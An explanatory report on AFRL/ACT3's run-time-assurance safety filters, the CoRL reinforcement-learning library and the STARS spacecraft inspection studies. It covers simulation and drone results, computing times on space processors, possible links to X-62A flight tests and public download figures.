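| 3 | 0.983 | −1 | 0.988 | 0.075 |

Both filters keep the craft below the limit. Simplex alternates between full thrust and full braking. This is called chattering, and it can wear out a thruster. A designer can reduce it by using a gentler backup controller or by keeping the backup in control until a release condition is met. ASIF approaches the limit smoothly, halving the remaining margin every second.

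### What the library automates

Before the run-time-assurance library existed, researchers usually had to work out the derivatives for an ASIF by hand for each new system. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) presents the library as a way to avoid this. The user writes h as a Python function, and JAX calculates its gradient ∇h at the current state by applying the chain rule to each operation in the function. This avoids the approximation error of estimating a slope from two nearby points. JAX also compiles the calculation into faster code.

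The saving is larger for constraints on position. If h is the distance to an obstacle minus a minimum distance, its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the thrust. The filter can't enforce a barrier constraint that its command doesn't affect. A high-order control barrier function solves this by defining

ψ = dh/dt + α₁(h)

and requiring dψ/dt + α₂(ψ) ≥ 0. The derivative of ψ contains the acceleration, and therefore the thrust. JAX calculates these repeated derivatives too.

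The library has four ready-made filters, which need different things from the user.

| Filter | Constraints | Model of the system | Backup controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Simplex | h, for the safe set | Prediction of the next state | Yes |
| Implicit Simplex | φ, for the allowable set | Prediction of the next state | Yes |
| Explicit ASIF | h, each with an α | f and g | No |
| Implicit ASIF | φ, each with an α | f, g and prediction of the next state | Yes, in a form JAX can differentiate |

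The user also has to specify the limits on the commands. Three of the four filters need a backup controller in addition to the constraints and the model of how the state changes, which are all they "simply require" according to the run-time-assurance README. Implicit ASIF needs the most because it applies barrier constraints along the simulated backup path, so it has to calculate how a small change in the present state would affect each later state on that path.

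Users can also wrap any filter of their own in the same interface, or run several in sequence. The highest-priority filter runs last, so its correction could undo an earlier one. The package includes a collection of filters for particular problems, called the "RTA Zoo", and a tutorial on a craft moving along a line.

JAX can't determine whether h describes a safe set. Ravaioli and colleagues take the proofs for their spacecraft constraints from earlier papers. For a new system, users have to supply the proof themselves, which is likely to be the hardest part of the work.

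### The filters in simulation

Ravaioli and colleagues tested explicit ASIF on five deputies inspecting one chief. Each deputy had its own filter and an ordinary feedback controller. The deputies had to avoid the chief and one another, slow down near the chief, stay below 2 metres per second along each axis and avoid pointing their sensors at the Sun. Each filter had ten constraints, four of them for avoiding the other deputies. The researchers made the controllers aggressive enough to break these rules.

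The filters maintained every constraint for the full 2,000 simulated seconds. Each simulation took an average of 1.43 seconds to run on an Intel Core i7 processor, although the five filters calculated a total of 50 gradients at each one-second step. That is about 0.14 milliseconds per filter per step, even counting the time spent on the rest of the simulation. When the researchers replaced the chief-collision constraint with a high-order one, the average rose only to 1.45 seconds. Explicit ASIF is fast enough for this problem on an ordinary computer, though a spacecraft's processor may be much slower.

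Dunlap and colleagues had earlier compared all four kinds of filter on docking. The deputy started 9.85 kilometres from the chief, with a controller that ignored the safety rules. Its speed limit fell as it approached the chief, and at distance d was 0.2 + 4nd, or about 0.61 metres per second at 100 metres. Its speed along each axis was also limited to 10 metres per second. All four filters kept the deputy within these limits, but their computing times differed greatly.

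| Filter | Average computing time, relative to the fastest | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Simplex | 1.00 | Held the deputy at the edge of the safe set |
| Explicit ASIF | 3.25 | Intervened before the edge and never touched it |
| Implicit Simplex | 11.31 | Chattered |
| Implicit ASIF | 13.33 | Looked the same as explicit ASIF |

Explicit Simplex avoided chattering because its backup controller applied exactly the thrust needed to keep the deputy on the boundary. The researchers recommend explicit filters where somebody can define the safe set, Simplex where computing time is short, and ASIF for physical tests and operations. These averages come from 100 simulations of one scenario. They predate the JAX framework, so the ratios may differ in the released library.

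### What the guarantee depends on

The mathematical guarantee applies to the model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from the equations. The time step can also matter, because the barrier constraint assumes that the filter updates its command continuously. If α(h) were 2h instead of 0.5h in the worked example, the filter would pass the full 1 newton for the first second, raising the speed to 0.983 metres per second. It would then allow 0.4 newtons for the next second, raising the speed to 1.017, above the limit. A shorter step or a shallower α would prevent this.

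Another gap in the model for several deputies is that each filter's equations include thrusters only for its own deputy and assume the others coast. The filter therefore doesn't anticipate a neighbour's thrust, although no deputies collided in the simulation.

The safe set also has to be correct. Dunlap and colleagues offer a proof that the thrusters can always enforce the distance-dependent speed limit, but its final condition compares a force with an acceleration. It checks the maximum thrust of 1 newton against a minimum that, with their values, comes to about 0.29 metres per second squared. One newton accelerates their 12-kilogram deputy at only 0.083 metres per second squared, so the condition fails once the units match. The filter may still be safe, because the 10-metre-per-second limits keep the deputy well below the speed assumed in the proof, but the published argument doesn't establish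 that.

Implicit filters avoid this kind of proof, but their results depend on how far ahead they simulate. Dunlap and colleagues simulate the backup path for five seconds, in which the deputy can change its speed along each axis by only about 0.4 metres per second. That is too little to join one of the coasting ellipses from 9.85 kilometres away, so the check can't establish that the deputy will stay safe after the five seconds end. The filters also check only selected points on the path, so they could miss a brief violation between points.

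A filter enforces only the constraints its designer has written down, so one that limits only speed won't prevent a slow collision. It also needs an accurate estimate of the current state. Hobbs and colleagues note that a failed navigation sensor on the F-16 could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. They recommend separate monitors that stop the filter from acting on missing or implausible readings.

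Finally, at least one command has to satisfy all the safety constraints at once. A deputy might need to brake to avoid the chief and accelerate to avoid another deputy behind it. The thrusters could satisfy either constraint alone, but no single thrust would satisfy both, so the ASIF calculation would have no solution.

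## Who has used the software, and for what?

The published studies that use ACT3's packages come from AFRL, its contractors and the universities that work with them. No clear example of independent use is known. Much of the research was part of Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS), a three-year AFRL programme to develop satellites controlled by neural networks, with safety filters to keep them within safe limits. Authors do not always name their software, so the evidence that a study used a given package is stronger in some cases than in others.

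### The 2023 inspection study

The best-documented use of CoRL is in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection using Illumination*, which reports policies trained with CoRL and RLlib. Two of its four authors were at Texas A&M University, one was at ACT3 and one was at Parallax Advanced Research, an AFRL contractor.

The policy receives 11 numbers: the deputy's position and velocity, the angle of the Sun, the number of points inspected so far, and the direction of the largest cluster of uninspected points. A network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons turns these into a thrust of up to 1 newton in either direction along each axis. It computes a new thrust every 10 seconds.

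At each step the reward is

r = 0.1 × (new points inspected) − w·ΔV − c,

where c is 1 if the deputy is within 15 metres of the chief's centre and 0 otherwise. ΔV, a standard measure of fuel use, is the change in speed that the thrusters produce:

ΔV = (|Fx| + |Fy| + |Fz|)·Δt/m.

The researchers had trouble choosing the weight w because the agent learned to end the episode quickly to save fuel when w was too high, and ignored fuel almost completely when it was too low. They settled on a form of curriculum learning in which the weight started at 0.001 and rose by 0.00005 whenever the agent had inspected more than 90% of the points on average over about one training iteration of 1,500 steps. It fell by the same amount when the average dropped below 80%. Reaching the maximum of 0.1 takes 1,980 increases, or about 3 million of the 10 million training steps. At that weight, using 1 metre per second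 of ΔV subtracts as much reward as inspecting one new point adds.

Each episode started with the deputy 50 to 100 metres from the chief and the Sun in a random direction. It ended when the deputy had inspected every point, crashed, or strayed more than 800 metres away. Otherwise it ended after about 3.4 hours, long enough for the Sun to circle the chief twice. The researchers trained ten policies from different random seeds for each of two lighting models and ran each trained policy 100 times.

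| Lighting model | Points inspected | ΔV (m/s) | Episode length (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sunlight is enough | 99.83% | 18.08 | 3,217 |
| Brightness must be in the accepted range | 98.82% | 16.25 | 3,181 |

The policies were nearly as fast as the task allows, because the Sun takes about 3,060 seconds to move halfway round the chief and light its far side. They used short bursts of thrust and otherwise let the deputy coast.

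These figures are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. They are a stable measure of typical performance but reveal little about the worst episodes, which matter most for a spacecraft. They also do not show how often the deputy inspected every point. The researchers compared the two lighting models with each other but not with a conventional controller, so the study shows that CoRL can train a capable inspection policy, but not that RL is the best way to get one.

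### Training with a safety filter

The inspection study used a penalty to discourage collisions. A safety filter can instead run during training, so that the agent never carries out a dangerous command, but the agent may come to rely on the filter. If a deputy approaches the chief too fast and the filter brakes for it, the deputy still docks safely and collects its reward, so the reward doesn't teach the policy to brake.

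A 2023 ablation study compared training set-ups that differed in how they used RTA and rewards, and it found this kind of dependence. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) report in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* that a filter could guide agents towards safe and successful behaviour. But unless the reward also encouraged that behaviour, for example by penalising each intervention, agents came to rely on the filter in risky states. A policy that relies on the filter could be dangerous if the filter failed or somebody switched it off.

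The STARS team also varied the agents' actions and observations. Agents inspected better when they chose from a few fixed levels of thrust, because good inspection needs only occasional adjustments to the orbit. They docked better with a continuous range of thrusts, because docking needs frequent fine corrections. Extra observations, such as the direction of uninspected points, were not necessary for inspection, but they helped agents learn faster and use less fuel. Hobbs and colleagues' summary of these experiments does not name the software, so the experiments are evidence about RL and safety filters more than about any particular ACT3 package.

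### Drones in place of spacecraft

Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) moved the team's inspection policies from pure simulation to drone flights, as described in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. A quadrotor served as the deputy, flying in a caged area at AFRL's LINCS laboratory while cameras tracked its position. The researchers shrank the distances and sped up the motion to fit the room. In the main experiments, 1 metre in the laboratory represented 65 metres in space, and 1 second represented 10 seconds.

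The paper does not name CoRL, but it refers readers to the 2023 inspection study for details of the training, and its table of 15 training settings is identical to one in a companion paper that does name CoRL. The networks therefore almost certainly came from CoRL.

The researchers trained 20 networks and chose four for the experiments. Ten of the 20 received only position and velocity, and the other ten received all 11 inputs. The following table gives the four networks' expected performance in simulation.

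| Network | Points inspected (of 99) | ΔV (m/s) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity, baseline | 98.6 | 73.6 | 59% |
| Position and velocity, highest reward | 95.3 | 36.2 | 93% |
| All inputs, baseline | 90.5 | 14.4 | 40% |
| All inputs, highest reward | 96.5 | 10.0 | 78% |

A network can inspect a high average number of points and still leave many inspections incomplete. The first network's average is what it would get by inspecting all 99 points in 59% of episodes and 98 in the rest (0.59 × 99 + 0.41 × 98 ≈ 98.6). The network with the highest reward completed the task less often than one that used more than three times as much fuel, because missing one point lowers the reward no more than using 1 metre per second of ΔV does.

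In the first set of six experiments, a computer simulated the spacecraft and the drone followed the simulated path. The policy and filter received no information about the drone's real position, so the flights did not test whether the policies could work with real measurements. The drone generally kept to the path, which made the flights useful for seeing what the policies do.

The researchers then repeated three of the experiments with the drone's measured state as the input. The policy reacted to noise, which made its thrust commands jumpy. After one orbit of the chief, the drone drifted off course towards a wall, and the laboratory's own safety filter had to intervene. Adding the separate spacecraft filter did not prevent this, because it had no constraint for the walls. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that a larger scale factor would have kept the drone's path away from the walls.

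The most direct test of the spacecraft filter used a conventional controller that deliberately steered the deputy into the chief. An explicit ASIF was supposed to keep the deputy at least 10 metres from the chief. With measured positions, the deputy crossed that boundary and then settled close to it. The filter stopped the deputy from continuing to the chief's centre but did not maintain its safety constraint. The boundary also left no room for error, because the filter treated the chief as having a radius of 5 metres, while the inspection points lay on a sphere of radius 10 metres. A deputy whose centre was exactly at the limit would already have been touching that sphere.

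When the researchers added the filter to a policy trained without one, the filter often intervened to enforce the speed limits. The deputy used 10 metres per second less ΔV but no longer inspected every point. Dunlap and colleagues conclude that the policy and filter are robust to real disturbances, but the results support only the weaker claim that both kept working with noisy data. The researchers propose filters that allow for disturbances, which would address the boundary violation.

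### Timing on space processors

A filter also has to finish its calculation before the spacecraft needs the next command. Processors that can withstand radiation tend to be years behind ordinary ones, and ASIF solves an optimisation problem at every step. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) measures how long this takes on three commercial Nvidia boards, which suit short missions in low orbit, and on the Unibap iX10, which tolerates some radiation.

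According to this paper, the networks came from CoRL and the filters were first developed in ACT3's RTA framework. However, the researchers did not run the filter package as released. They used other numerical libraries in Python on the Nvidia boards and C++ on the iX10, so the times apply to the method, not the package.

The table gives times for the filter alone, which started from safe states and received random commands to correct. The typical time is the interquartile mean. Discrete ASIF is a variant that checks the state a whole time step ahead, which helps when the filter can update only slowly.

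| Filter | AGX Orin, typical (ms) | AGX Orin, longest (ms) | iX10, typical (ms) | iX10, longest (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit ASIF | 2.75 | 13.2 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Implicit ASIF, 10-second steps | 6.11 | 19.1 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Implicit ASIF, 1-second steps | 12.6 | 27.6 | 5.60 | 8.72 |
| Discrete ASIF, 1-second step | 16.5 | 47.6 | 4.21 | 17,362 |
| Discrete ASIF, 10-second step | 21.8 | 50.2 | 8.83 | 60,000 (stopped) |

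Dunlap and colleagues report that a network and explicit ASIF together can produce a safe command in under 20 milliseconds. The longest combined time was 15 milliseconds on the AGX Orin and 2 milliseconds on the iX10. But the filter alone once took 148 milliseconds on the smallest Nvidia board, when tested with random commands and states that might already be unsafe. That is still far less than the 10 seconds between commands in training.

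Discrete ASIF is the exception. Its optimisation problem is usually nonlinear, and on the iX10 the solver sometimes ran until the researchers' 60-second limit stopped it. A spacecraft using discrete ASIF would need a fallback command for such cases. The researchers think a better solver could shorten these times considerably.

The iX10's advantage over the Nvidia boards is probably due largely to C++, which usually runs much faster than Python. The researchers did not test a radiation-hardened processor, the kind designed for long missions, so the result does not cover the slowest computers a satellite might carry.

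### What the STARS programme did next

By January 2025, the STARS team had moved beyond a single deputy that always faces the chief. Hobbs and colleagues describe agents that control rotation as well as position, a later version with varying numbers of deputies, and filters that enforce 14 constraints at once, including limits on power and temperature. ACT3's safe-autonomy-sims package has tasks that match both kinds of agent, so it probably contains this work.

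One line of work dealt with the fuel weight that had been hard to set in 2023. The team trained agents over a range of weights, so that an operator could decide during a mission how to balance saving fuel against inspection. These agents used much less fuel than the baseline agents and still inspected well.

In another paper, one policy chose waypoints and a second flew three satellites between them to cover 20 fixed inspection points. Learning to avoid collisions was difficult. A collision was practically certain when two waypoints were less than 250 metres apart and the satellites' paths were likely to cross.

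University researchers contributed to several of these projects. David Copp at the University of California, Irvine, worked with the team on planning three-dimensional docking paths. Researchers at Stanford University helped try to prove that a two-dimensional docking policy eventually achieves its goal. These partnerships show that the tasks interested people outside AFRL, but a co-author in the laboratory can answer questions and fix software problems, and independent users can't count on that help.

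STARS remained a research programme for a hypothetical mission. Hobbs and colleagues deferred studies of how well operators work with the system, and they do not report a flight in space.

### The link to flight tests

CoRL may also be connected to military aircraft. AFRL's PyPI page for the library lists three articles as related publications besides the CoRL paper. One is Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023), about the X-62A, a modified F-16 that experimental software can control, with a safety pilot on board who can take over at any time.

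On 9 December 2022 the X-62A flew with two AI systems within hours of each other. One came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the defence research agency DARPA, and the other from AFRL's Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO). Within a week ACE had made about eight flights and AACO about six. ACE's software fought simulated opponents at close range, while AACO's did basic flying and navigation and some simulated fights with an enemy beyond visual range. Breaking Defense's report on the flights does not mention CoRL.

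The second article, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL, AFTC collaborate on future technology via weeklong autonomy summit*, has a connection to ACT3. It covers a November 2022 talk by Terry Wilson, an ACT3 director who also managed AACO. Wilson said that AACO combined rule-based agents with RL agents and trained them in AFSIM, a military simulation framework. He described the programme's training and evaluation frameworks as "100% government-owned". CoRL fits that description, but this article doesn't name it either. The title of the third article, *Demonstrating and testing machine learning applications in aerospace*, mentions neither CoRL nor a particular aircraft.

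Another clue is the line "update for task needed for flight tests" in AFRL's release notes for CoRL 2.13.0. The entry doesn't specify the aircraft or the programme, and the change could have been for simulations in preparation for a flight.

AACO probably used CoRL for at least some of its training. ACT3 developed CoRL and had a leading role in AACO, and CoRL's developers listed the F-16 article on its page. But there is no proof that a policy trained with CoRL controlled the X-62A, and no sign of a link between CoRL and the ACE dogfights. AACO may have used a private version of CoRL that differed from the public one.

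The same uncertainty applies to AACO's later flights. Its agents also flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed aircraft, in formation with an F-15E. The Air Force Research Laboratory says in a photo caption that the agents were developed through millions of hours of AFSIM simulation and ten X-62A flights, but it does not mention CoRL. The articles also do not connect ACT3's safety-filter library to these aircraft. Wilson said the X-62A was protected by its safety pilots and a separate monitor that blocks commands that would put the aircraft in an unsafe state.

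### Researchers with no link to the laboratory

If ACT3's packages had become standard tools, they would probably appear in papers about similar simulators. *SmallSatSim* (Schwartz, Hansson et al., 2026) presents an open-source toolkit for small satellites that work close to other objects. It comes from researchers at ETH Zürich, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and two American universities. The toolkit covers inspection, docking and RL, as safe-autonomy-sims does.

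Their review of related work covers more than a dozen simulators and RL libraries, including Basilisk, a spacecraft simulator, and RLlib, on which CoRL depends. It does not mention CoRL or any of ACT3's other packages. They argue that existing simulators do not emphasise fast, differentiable simulation for learning, so ACT3's safe-autonomy-simulation, which has experimental JAX support, would have been an obvious comparison.

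SmallSatSim also has features that ACT3's docking and inspection tasks appear to lack. It models the forces between two spacecraft when they touch, and it can simulate thrusters that stick open or closed. It includes its own version of PPO, so users don't need an outside RL library. For docking with contact, a researcher starting today could reasonably choose it over ACT3's packages, although ACT3 has the more developed collection of safety filters.

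Four years after CoRL's first release, the known studies that use the packages are all connected to AFRL and its partners. There may be other users outside the laboratory, since students and companies could use the packages without publishing, and some authors don't name their tools.

### Stars, forks and downloads

Public usage figures are also small. Ecosyste.ms' 2024 record for *act3-ace/CoRL* lists 27 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and one fork (a user's own copy of the repository). Seven people had written its 45 public commits (recorded changes). By November 2024, Snyk counted 32 stars, two forks and still seven contributors.

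| Package | Date | Stars | Forks | Contributors | Downloads in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoRL | May 2024 | 27 | 1 | 7 | 194 |
| CoRL | November 2024 | 32 | 2 | 7 | Not available |
| run-time-assurance | May 2024 | 6 | 0 | 3 | Not available |
| safe-autonomy-sims | May 2026 | Not available | Not available | Not available | 105 |

The download figure for CoRL and the figures for *act3-ace/run-time-assurance* come from Ecosyste.ms. The figure for safe-autonomy-sims comes from PyPI Stats, which also shows 17 downloads in the latest week and one in the latest day. Popular Python packages are downloaded millions of times a month.

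The 105 downloads may have come from fewer than 105 users. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, the underlying data has an entry for each download, whether a person or an automated system made it. Many software projects test each change on a fresh virtual machine, which downloads every package again, so one developer can cause dozens of downloads in a week.

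Mirrors, servers that copy all of PyPI, also add to the download counts. PyPI Stats excludes known mirrors, but others can remain, as can other automated programs. According to the *Guide* on a separate commercial site also called PyPI Stats, that site's counts may include both mirrors and automated builds. The totals for different packages also overlap. Safe-autonomy-sims requires CoRL and run-time-assurance, so one new installation can add a download to all three.

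The figures can also be too low. A government team may install the software from an internal server, which PyPI doesn't count, or download it once and share it among many computers, which PyPI counts as one download. This matters for CoRL because ACT3 seems to do most of its development in a private repository. GitHub stars don't capture internal use either, and GitHub shows how often a repository has been cloned only to people with write access.

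The public numbers are therefore a poor measure of how much the Air Force uses CoRL. They are better evidence about the outside community, since an independent researcher would normally get the code from GitHub or PyPI. That community would be small even if each of those 105 downloads came from a different person.
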